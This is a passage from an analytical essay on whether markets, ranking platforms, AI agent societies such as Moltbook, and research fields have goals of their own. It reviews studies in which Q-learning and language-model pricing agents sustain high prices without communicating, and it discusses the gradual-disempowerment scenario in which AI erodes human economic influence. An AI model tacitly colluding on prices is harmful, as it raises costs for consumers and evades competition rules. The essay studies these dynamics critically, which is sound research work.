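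- It changes without jumps as prices change.
- Its total value is zero at any prices, because people can spend only what they have.
- It depends only on relative prices.

Debreu proved that any pattern with these properties is the excess demand of some collection of ordinary consumers, as long as no price is too close to zero. A market of such consumers may have several equilibria and may not return to any of them after a disturbance. A market may therefore fail even the old feedback test of goal-directedness.

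Kirman used the theorem to criticize the common practice in macroeconomics of modeling all consumers as one "representative" consumer. Such a model may fit past sales but stop fitting when a new tax changes incomes. In 1984, the economist Michael Jerison gave a numerical example in which the representative consumer prefers one situation to another while every real consumer prefers the opposite. A goal that perfectly predicts a market's purchases may therefore be one that would leave everyone in the market worse off if it were pursued.

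Kirman and a co-author proved that almost any pattern of excess demand is possible even if everyone has the same preferences and nearly the same income. But Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont found that a suitable spread of incomes or preferences can make total demand well behaved even when individual demand isn't. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in a market, but finding out what usually happens requires data on real incomes and tastes.

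A goal that varies with incomes would fit the bread market, where the share of spending that goes on bread is always 0.2 + 0.6 × Ada's share of income. This rule predicts the effect of any redistribution, so the market might pass Jørgensen and colleagues' test for a collective agent. But the rule only combines what we already know about Ada and Ben, and the market does nothing to restore its bread purchases when Ada loses income.

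### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Sellers who keep prices high are a better candidate for a group with its own goal. Computer scientists had already simulated learning programs that charged high prices, but *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to show clearly how such programs keep prices high.

They simulated two firms, each of which chose one of 15 prices in every period. Each firm used *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each price a that it could charge in each situation s, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. The entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

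new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) · old Q(s, a) + η · (profit + δ · best entry for the new situation).

Here η is the speed of learning and δ is the value of future profit relative to present profit. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest entry. They can't communicate, and nobody instructs them to collude.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They measured the result by

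Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the firms charge what a single owner of both would charge. On average, Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings. In the main version it was 0.85, falling to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices gradually climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the original cut unprofitable. After a small forced cut, both programs first set prices even lower than the forced one, which would be unusual for a system that was simply settling back into a stable state. When the programs gave much less weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), Δ fell to 0.16, and it was also small when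 they had no memory of past prices.

With mid-range settings, the programs learned for an average of 850,000 periods before settling, or about 97 years if prices change every hour.

Economists also dispute what the results mean. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that some critics have shown that programs can reach seemingly collusive prices because they explore too little. Others found that the outcome depends on the program's design, particularly on whether it also learns from the profits that other prices would have brought. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

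### The right price for the wrong reason

Sellers can also reach high prices without any strategy towards one another. Suppose two shops each pay £10 for a heater, and each sells 100 − 2p + r heaters a week, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If each shop chooses its most profitable price given the other's, both charge £40. A single owner of both shops would charge £55.

Now suppose the two shops have usually raised and lowered their prices together, perhaps because both follow the weather. Each shop's program estimates demand from that shop's own prices and sales and leaves out the rival's price. In its data, each £1 rise reduces sales by one heater instead of two, because the rival's price rose as well. The program therefore estimates that the shop sells 100 − p heaters at a price of £p, and for that demand the best price is £55. With the rival at £55, the shop would earn most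 by charging £43.75, but the program's data contain no week in which only one shop cut its price.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple methods of estimating demand and then choosing a price can systematically produce high prices without punishments or threats. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, identifies learned tit-for-tat and statistical mistakes as two routes to high prices. According to the survey, a competition authority would struggle to act against either because collusion law focuses on explicit agreements.

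### Petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations.

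Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the pricing software. In an early draft, Assad and the same co-authors put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors, and at 28% for two-station markets where both had adopted it. The gains seem to depend on how the programs interact. If the software had merely helped each station understand its customers, stations without competitors and lone adopters should have gained too.

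The study doesn't show whose goal the high margins served. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted the software of one company, a2i Systems. If two rivals use rules from the same designer, their prices may stay high because the designer wrote rules that keep them high. Comparing pairs of stations that share a supplier with pairs that don't would help settle this.

### Language models as shopkeepers

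Language models can arrive at high prices without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in much the same simulated market and told them to maximise long-run profit. Within 300 periods, the agents were charging well above the competitive price. Small changes in the instructions affected their prices and profits. Agents told not to undermine profitability came close to the monopoly profit, while agents reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales charged less. A 2026 revision reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

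The agents wrote down plans for their next move. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the agent lowered its price by about as much. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Writing about avoiding price wars in the plans therefore seems to be part of what raises prices.

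The punishments were mild, however. According to the paper's regression, if one firm permanently cut its price by £1, the other would eventually cut its own by about 20p under the first set of instructions and 3p under the second.

Lee put four language models in four-firm markets, using the cheapest version from each developer with little or no reasoning. Δ reached 0.79 in markets where all four firms used Claude, 0.72 in all-Gemini markets and 0.24 in all-DeepSeek markets. Prices in all-GPT markets never settled and often drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing the models didn't reliably restore competition, since markets with two Gemini firms and two Claude firms had the highest Δ, at 0.92.

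After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its own price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%. High prices in these markets seem to have lasted mainly because the models stopped reacting. Many of the late undercuts must have been tiny, though, because the models often kept their prices unchanged and were still within two cents of the rival's. A large forced cut, like the one in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, would be a better test of whether they retaliate.

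### A joint goal or separate learning

Calvano and colleagues' programs pass the old feedback test because they punish a price cut and then return to high prices. This response fits two explanations equally well. The pair may behave like one agent that seeks high joint profit, or each program may have learned what is most profitable for itself, given how the other reacts. Each program's table lists its response to all 225 possible pairs of prices, so an observer who has both tables can predict every move without referring to a joint goal.

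A forced price cut also can't reveal a collective agent in Jørgensen and colleagues' sense, because it changes one action while the programs keep following fixed rules. Lowering one firm's costs and letting the programs learn again would be more informative. A single owner of both firms would then shift sales to the one with lower costs. Calvano and colleagues trained programs with unequal costs, and the gains from high prices went disproportionately to the less efficient firm. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, Δ fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The programs behaved more like two sellers who had reached a bargain but couldn't compensate each other than like a single owner. They might still have been maximising a weighted compromise between the firms' interests, as a household can between its members' interests.

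Some of Lee's results are harder to reconcile with a joint goal. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, above the monopoly price of 2.05. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00 until the end, and each firm earned less than half what it would have under ordinary competition. A group that sought joint profit would have lowered its prices.

Another experiment would replace one trained program with a program trained alongside a different partner. If prices stayed high from the start, each program would probably have learned to charge high prices against any rival. If prices collapsed, the high prices would depend on something the original pair had learned together. To test for a common goal, an experimenter could then hide the rivals' prices but let the programs also set delivery charges. If the programs used those charges to restore their joint profit, that would be much better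 evidence of a common goal than any price war. Calvano and colleagues' programs priced almost competitively when they had no memory, but they could set only prices, so they had no other way to restore their profit.

### If people stop earning

A market can greatly affect people without having a goal. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that step-by-step progress in AI could erode people's influence over the economy and other social systems, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system. In their economic argument, markets serve people partly because firms need their labour and spending. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages fall and people have less to spend. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows this path to the point where people can't afford basic necessities.

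The bread market shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose Ada lives on her wages, and her share of total income falls from 50% to 5%. Bread's share of spending then falls from 50% to 23%. If she earned nothing, market demand would depend only on what Ben wants. Negishi's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that everyone starts with something of value to sell.

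One objection is that wages aren't the only source of income. If AI made an economy much richer, a modest tax could pay for pensions or a basic income, and people would keep spending even if no firm needed their work. They could then lose their jobs without losing their influence over what firms produce. But this depends on governments continuing to pay people whose labour and taxes they no longer need.

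AI systems also have owners. If the owners receive the income that workers lose, the result is extreme inequality among people, which is different from people in general losing influence. Concluding that people in general would lose influence requires the further assumption that firms run by AI would mostly trade with one another and reinvest what they earn, so that little of their output would reach any person.

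*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their place in society. Mass unemployment could reduce the sales that pay for new AI systems, or lead voters to demand limits on them. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, although an interrupted one could still end badly for people who have lost their incomes. Economists could look for early signs by tracking the share of total spending that comes from wages, and whether firms change what they produce as it falls.

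## Online platforms and societies of AI agents

The owner of an online platform chooses what its ranking algorithm should maximise, whereas nobody sets a target for a whole market. The target is usually *engagement*, which covers clicks, replies, viewing time and similar reactions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement.

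If an online platform fills up with angry posts, the agent behind the pattern might be the ranking algorithm, the company, or the whole feedback loop between the algorithm, creators and users. Changing what the algorithm optimizes for would help distinguish these possibilities.

| Supposed agent | Goal to test | Likely response to a new ranking target |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking algorithm | Engagement | It ranks posts by the new target |
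| The company | Engagement, or the revenue it brings | Staff reverse the change, or find another way to keep people on the site |
| The whole loop | Angry posts | Creators and users bring the angry posts back, without help from staff |

An algorithm that keeps learning from users' reactions adapts more than the fixed system of points Facebook used in 2018, but the company still sets its target. The loop between the algorithm and its users would have a goal of its own only if the old pattern returned after staff had changed the target and made no further changes.

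### How the loop works

1. The algorithm predicts how a user will react to each available post and puts the posts with the highest predictions first.
2. The user reacts to some of them, and may follow the accounts that wrote them.
3. The company trains the algorithm on these reactions.
4. Creators see which of their posts reached the most people, and make more like them.
5. The new posts and new follows change what the algorithm has to choose from.

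Platforms can motivate creators with exposure as well as money. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that rewards its less able creators with exposure alone and its most able with both. In the model, whole categories of content can disappear when creators know things that the platform doesn't, even though nobody intended to remove them.

Creators can also change a platform's content while its algorithm stays the same. In the simulation *CHASE* (2026), one language model ranked documents, a second repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. Across six subject areas, the features the ranker favoured became a poorer guide to quality. Because the ranker stayed fixed, the simulation shows how a pattern can develop but not whether creators would restore it if the ranker changed.

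Changing how a platform ranks posts can test whether something restores an outcome after it is disturbed. Suppose 40% of the posts that people see on a neighbourhood website are angry. The company stops ranking posts by how many comments it predicts they will get and starts ranking them by whether readers call them useful. The angry share drops to 20% within a day, because the algorithm now picks different posts from the same supply. If the share stays there or falls further as creators adapt, the creators were only following the reward. If it climbs back to 40% under the new target, something is restoring it.

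The recovery could still have happened because readers find angry posts useful and each creator has discovered this separately. In that case, a model of individual creators might predict the recovery as well as a model that assigns a goal to the loop. Adding a second, different kind of disturbance, such as a limit on how often anyone can post, would make the test harder to pass by luck.

### Experiments on what people see

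The main field studies have changed or compared what users see, without changing what creators gain from their posts. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

| What readers reported | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent, in standard deviations |
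|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows compare a capability with a baseline. The algorithm was barely better than a chronological feed at finding tweets that people say they want, and it was worse for political tweets. Yet in Twitter's own earlier experiments, the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement is therefore a better description of the algorithm's goal than users' stated wishes.

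Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user wanted to see them. The resulting selection was less angry and less hostile, but mainly because it left out hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform that adopted this target might become more pleasant and more one-sided. But creators wrote all these tweets under the old target, and might write differently under a new one.

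In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's social media feeds in real time. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension. It used a language model to find posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

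Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended the experiment 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder. The error ranges for both estimates nearly include zero (the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06). Anger and sadness also changed during the week, but the changes were not significant in the survey afterwards.

Engagement didn't change significantly either, and Piccardi and colleagues expect any effect to be small. If they are right, a company that pursues engagement has little reason to keep hostile posts near the top. But their estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect is small. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46% instead of 0.74%. When the extension added hostile posts, both rates were higher than in the control group.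 All these differences could be due to chance, but a real 16% drop in likes would be large enough to matter to a company.

### When the algorithm is switched off

Recommenders may also change what people want, and MacDermott and colleagues proposed their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, partly for such cases. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on whether recommenders do this. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks.

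Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It didn't change which party they identified with or how they felt about the parties. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions.

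Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to whom people follow. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with chronological feeds that had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who didn't switch. Milli and colleagues' chronological baseline probably also reflected some of the algorithm's influence, so their comparison may understate its effects. However, people had chosen their original feeds, and those who chose the chronological one may be more easily influenced by the algorithm for other reasons.

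Opinions that persist after the algorithm is turned off don't show that the loop between users and algorithm has a goal of maintaining them, since an effect can last after its cause has stopped. An experimenter could test for such a goal by removing the accounts users had newly followed from their feeds and checking whether they ended up following similar ones. Even if they did, their new tastes might explain the recovery without any goal of the loop.

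A shift in users' opinions isn't evidence that the algorithm aims to cause one. Suppose two users react to posts in the same way, but one will close her account tomorrow and the other will stay for years. An algorithm that maximises immediate reactions should treat them alike, while one that shapes tastes to increase later engagement should treat them differently, because changing the tastes of someone who is leaving produces no later engagement. The platform could run this comparison, but outsiders would find it very hard.

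### Testing a society of agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum intended only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents typically run every few hours, read some posts and decide whether to write anything. By April it had more than two million registered agents. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether so many agents would produce collective intelligence without anyone organising them. They used disguised agents of their own to post three kinds of task and waited for replies.

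| Task | Posts | Posts with outside comments | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | Threads reached the right answer to 3 |
| School maths problems, with the necessary facts scattered among comments | 103 | 10 | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Counting games, where each reply gives the next number | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments were right |

The exam questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark for testing leading AI models. Of these posts, 98.4% drew no comments, and the threads produced correct answers to 0.14% of the questions. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that Moltbook shows "a stark absence of collective intelligence".

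The test mainly measures participation. If all 35 threads with comments had reached the right answer, Moltbook would have scored 1.6%, still far below either model. On those 35 questions, the threads got three right, GPT-5.2 got five and Claude got seven. GPT-5.2 got only three right when the researchers reran it on the same questions for another comparison. These differences are too small to show much about whether discussion helps.

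The baseline was also weak, and a stronger one would have made Moltbook look worse. Both models ran with reasoning switched off, and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro got 15 of the 35 questions right.

Li and colleagues also report that threads never did better than their individual comments. This can't show that agents gain nothing from one another, because of how the study scored answers. It counted a question as individually solved if any comment gave the right answer, and as jointly solved if the thread as a whole arrived at it. Suppose four agents each contribute one step of a proof and a fifth writes down the conclusion. The question counts as individually solved too, because the fifth comment contains the right answer. A thread can beat its best comment only if the discussion implies an answer that nobody states. It does worse if one agent gives the right answer and the others reject it.

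Discussion might still help someone who reads it. Li and colleagues removed the comments that stated answers and gave the rest to nine models. Three models then answered more questions correctly, five answered fewer, and one answered the same number. This is weak evidence either way, because one question changes a model's score by nearly three percentage points.

The school problems are the best evidence that Moltbook's agents can use what others have written, but each solver could read the facts and do the sum alone, so the problems didn't require agents to reason together. The counting games could have tested coordination, but with only 17 comments across 15 threads, few games can have got beyond the first reply.

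The test is a poor measure of capability because nobody had assigned these tasks to the agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the agents also work as personal assistants and programmers, and that they don't have to take part in the forum. An agent that ignores a stranger's counting game may be sensibly saving its owner money. To measure capability, researchers could ask owners to instruct a random sample of agents to take part, then compare the answers the agents reach in discussion with a vote among the same agents working separately. They could also post the questions on a human forum to see whether people ignore them too.

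The silence does show that a large membership isn't enough to make agents work together. Conversations on ordinary Moltbook posts are shallow too, and few threads go beyond one round of replies. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) likewise attributes the lack of collective intelligence to how the agents interact.

### Who was posting

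In its first days, Moltbook became famous for agents that founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and declared hostility to humanity. If agents had done this unprompted, it might have indicated goals that no owner had given them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) traced six such phenomena and found that none clearly began with an agent acting on its own.

The method relies on the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.30. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by people.

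The first figure is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and, with nobody prompting it, posts with probability *p* each time. The number of wakings from one post to the next averages 1/*p*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the agent's score is √(1 − *p*). If it posts half the time, it scores 0.71 and falls into the ambiguous middle group. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three wakings out of four. Such an agent would never score above 1, so the 54.8% need another explanation. The obvious explanation is that people prompted the agents, although an agent might also post in bursts when it finds more to respond to.

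Moltbook closed for 44 hours after a security breach, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. This suggests that accounts with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated the posts.

Other evidence of human control doesn't depend on timing. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened, after which their share fell to 0.5%. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, and that it could not be confirmed that every account belonged to an AI agent.

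An agent that posts without prompting may still be pursuing its owner's goal. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If a thousand agents promote the same cryptocurrency, an investigator should read those files before concluding that the community has a goal of its own.

Owners still matter after they set up their agents. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, analysed 13.5 million Moltbook posts and comments from January to June. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distances between texts. Over time, individual agents' posts became less varied, and different agents' posts became slightly more alike.

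This narrowing could be mistaken for a collective goal. Some agents stayed unusually varied, however, and Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out why. Owners of the more varied agents tended to value novelty, supply unusual material and replace it when the agent grew repetitive. Communities with more of these agents also had more varied posts from everyone else. If the community were pursuing sameness, other agents would probably counteract the new material, but the study reports no sign of that. Owners were not assigned to agents at random, so the study can't show that the owners' efforts caused the variety.

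### How agents settle on a convention

Some of Moltbook's patterns may be harder to trace to the agents' owners. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. Such enforcement could return a community to its old behaviour after a disturbance. But on an open platform, it is hard to know who started a norm or what would have happened without it.

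In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. If their letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. The agents remembered only their last five rounds, and nobody told them that they belonged to a larger group. With all four models tested, the whole population came to use the same letter. Populations of 200 agents did so too.

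Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents showed no preference at first. With only Q and M available, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, which is consistent with no preference. But they reacted differently to the two letters after failing to match. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. These differences accumulated until the population favoured M.

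Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that arises without individual bias, and rightly conclude that developers should test groups of agents as well as single ones. But the agents were unbiased only before they had any memories. An observer could see the bias and predict the group's preference from a table of how one agent responds to every possible history. The members' ways of responding are therefore enough to explain the preference for M, without assuming that the group has a goal of its own.

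The researchers also tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2%, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In some Llama 3.1 populations, the weaker convention collapsed without any such agents. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, if so few agents can overturn a convention in some populations, a few very active accounts could have a lot of influence on a platform like Moltbook.

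A convention that survives this pressure is persistent, but persistence alone doesn't show that the population has a goal, since a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom when pushed. If the experimenters removed the agreed letter from the list, the agents would presumably settle on another. The goal "agree on a letter" would then predict the population's behaviour better than "use M" does. But the researchers had told every agent to maximise its own points, and an agent could earn points only by matching its partner, so these individual instructions may explain the agreement.

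## Research communities and teams of AI researchers

Unlike a platform, a research field has no owner to set its goal. Funders, journals and universities reward some kinds of work over others, but none of them directs a whole field. A field also has no clear boundary. A physicist who reports an error in a biology paper to its author has briefly taken part in biology, and the software they both use may affect their results as much as any colleague does. A laboratory or project team has a list of members and usually a stated aim, so it is an easier place to start measuring.

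### Thinking spread across a crew

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the crew of an American naval ship worked out the ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the bridge sighted landmarks and called in the bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. Nobody did the whole calculation, and part of it took place on the chart. Hutchins called this *distributed cognition*, meaning reasoning whose steps are spread across several people and their instruments.

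On one return to harbour, the ship lost power and its main compass failed, so the crew had to add several corrections to each bearing by hand. They worked haphazardly at first, then settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic that none of them had designed. A crew that recovers its performance by a new method easily passes the old feedback test of goal-directedness, but the navy had given this crew its goal.

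The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she argued that when an experiment has hundreds of members and nobody can check the whole result, the knower is the experiment itself rather than any one person.

The philosopher Ronald Giere agreed that such laboratories distribute cognition, but held that only the people in them know or intend anything. In one of his examples, astronomers pointed the Hubble Space Telescope at a cluster of galaxies whose gravity acts as an extra lens. If everything that contributed to the observation belonged to one mind, that mind would stretch across about two billion light years. This is a good reason not to infer an agent from shared thinking alone. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the ship's crew is an agent, because the evidence there is how the crew responded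 when something went wrong.

### Why a field needs disagreement

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a community should spread its members across rival methods. Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. A method used by n chemists succeeds with probability 0.8n/(n + 2) if the method is X-rays and 0.4n/(n + 2) if it is model building. If each chemist chose the likelier method, all ten would use X-rays and succeed with probability 0.67. If three of them built models instead, and the two methods failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would rise to 0.71.

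A prize can produce this split. Suppose each successful method earns one prize, and everyone who used that method is equally likely to win it. If all ten chemists use X-rays, each has a 6.7% chance of a prize, but the first to switch to models would have a 13.3% chance. Once three have switched, nobody gains by changing methods. A community can therefore do better when its members are ambitious than when they care only about truth. However, the variety is a by-product of the prize and would disappear without it, so it is not evidence that the community itself aims at variety.

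The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that scientists can become more reliable by communicating less. Suppose some doctors are comparing a new drug with an old one that cures half of its patients. They know the new drug cures either 60% or 40%, and at first think 60% is twice as likely. Each cure multiplies these odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Once a doctor has seen two more failures than cures, the odds are 2/1.5² = 0.89, and the doctor returns to the old drug.

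Suppose the new drug actually cures 60% of patients. If patients come one at a time and every doctor sees every result, the probability that the shared record will at some point show two more failures than cures is (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9, or 44%. Everyone then drops the drug, so no new results arrive to correct the mistake. If ten doctors kept their results to themselves, each would still have a 44% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all ten would do so is (4/9)¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,300.

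In Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), simulated scientists who shared results only with two neighbours found the better option more often than those who shared with everyone, but they took longer. When bad luck turned a few of them away from the better option, others kept testing it and eventually won them back. With no sharing at all, the unlucky scientists would have stayed with the worse option for good. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that the advantage of limited sharing appears mainly when the problem is hard, because the options are nearly equal or there are few scientists with little data.

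Some groups of researchers set themselves a goal. In the mid-1930s, several young French mathematicians decided to write a modern textbook of analysis under the name Nicolas Bourbaki. They read drafts aloud, criticized them harshly and gave them to another member to rewrite, and they published only what everyone accepted. The textbook grew into a treatise on the foundations of much of mathematics. Members retired at fifty, and their successors were still adding volumes eighty years after the group began.

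The Bourbaki group of mathematicians meets Pettit's conditions for a group agent, since it had standing procedures for deciding what to do and kept to its project after all the founders had left. It is less clear that the treatise was the group's own goal, since recruits presumably joined because they wanted to write it. The field of analysis produced far more mathematics than Bourbaki did over the same decades, but it had no meeting that could decide to drop a subject for the whole field.

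### What AI changes in a field

Hao and colleagues found a slightly narrower range of topics in papers that used AI. Their study covered biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics, using data from OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research. The data ran from 1980 to 2025, according to Physics World. A language model identified the papers that used AI. Measured against experts' labels, it had an *F1-score* of 0.875 out of 1, a score that falls if the model flags papers that didn't use AI or misses some that did.

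| Scientists or papers that use AI, compared with the rest | Difference |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist | 4.85 times as many |
| Time taken to become a research leader | 1.4 years less |
| Range of topics covered by all the papers | 4.63% narrower |
| Engagement between scientists | 22% lower |

University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* gives these figures and describes AI as the cause. That probably goes too far for the first three rows, because early adopters may already have been more productive than their colleagues. The last two rows are worrying together. In Zollman's model, less communication helps because it preserves different approaches. If scientists engage less with one another while their topics converge, they may suffer the drawbacks of poor communication without getting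 that benefit.

More papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who seemed to be writing with AI posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a preprint site, and over 50% more on two similar sites. In papers written with AI, complex prose was no longer a rough sign of good work. They also found that AI led researchers to a more varied set of earlier work.

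AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, seems to have broadened protein research. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with proteins whose structure was already known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second, shifting attention towards less-studied proteins. Biologists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, and early drug development has not yet shifted in the same way.

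### Does a field want to be narrow?

Shared incentives explain Hao and colleagues' result more simply than the idea that science has acquired a goal of working on what AI does well. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about the same project, argues that local incentives push scientists to optimise what they already know instead of looking for what they don't. If AI works best where data are plentiful, and papers that use it earn more citations, thousands of ambitious people will choose the same data-rich topics without any of them caring how wide the field is. This is Kitcher's argument in reverse, since here the rewards draw researchers together instead of spreading them across different topics.

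The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when a neglected topic becomes easy to study. If scientists were only following data and rewards, they should move to it. If the field had a goal of staying narrow, something should pull them back, perhaps referees who reject the new work or funders who stop supporting it. AlphaFold came close to providing this test, because it supplied predicted structures for proteins that had none. Basic researchers moved towards those proteins, and Hill and Stein's results show no sign of anything pulling them back. Drug developers did not follow, but that could have many causes, including the years it takes to start a project. This evidence comes from one tool in one field. Still, only the explanation based on data and rewards predicts both the narrowing and the broadening.

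### Ten thousand agents and a rumour

Laboratories that run many AI agents at once are more like Bourbaki than like a research field, because somebody has stated an aim for the work. The largest known case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can ever reach unlimited speed under these equations, and the answer is yes.

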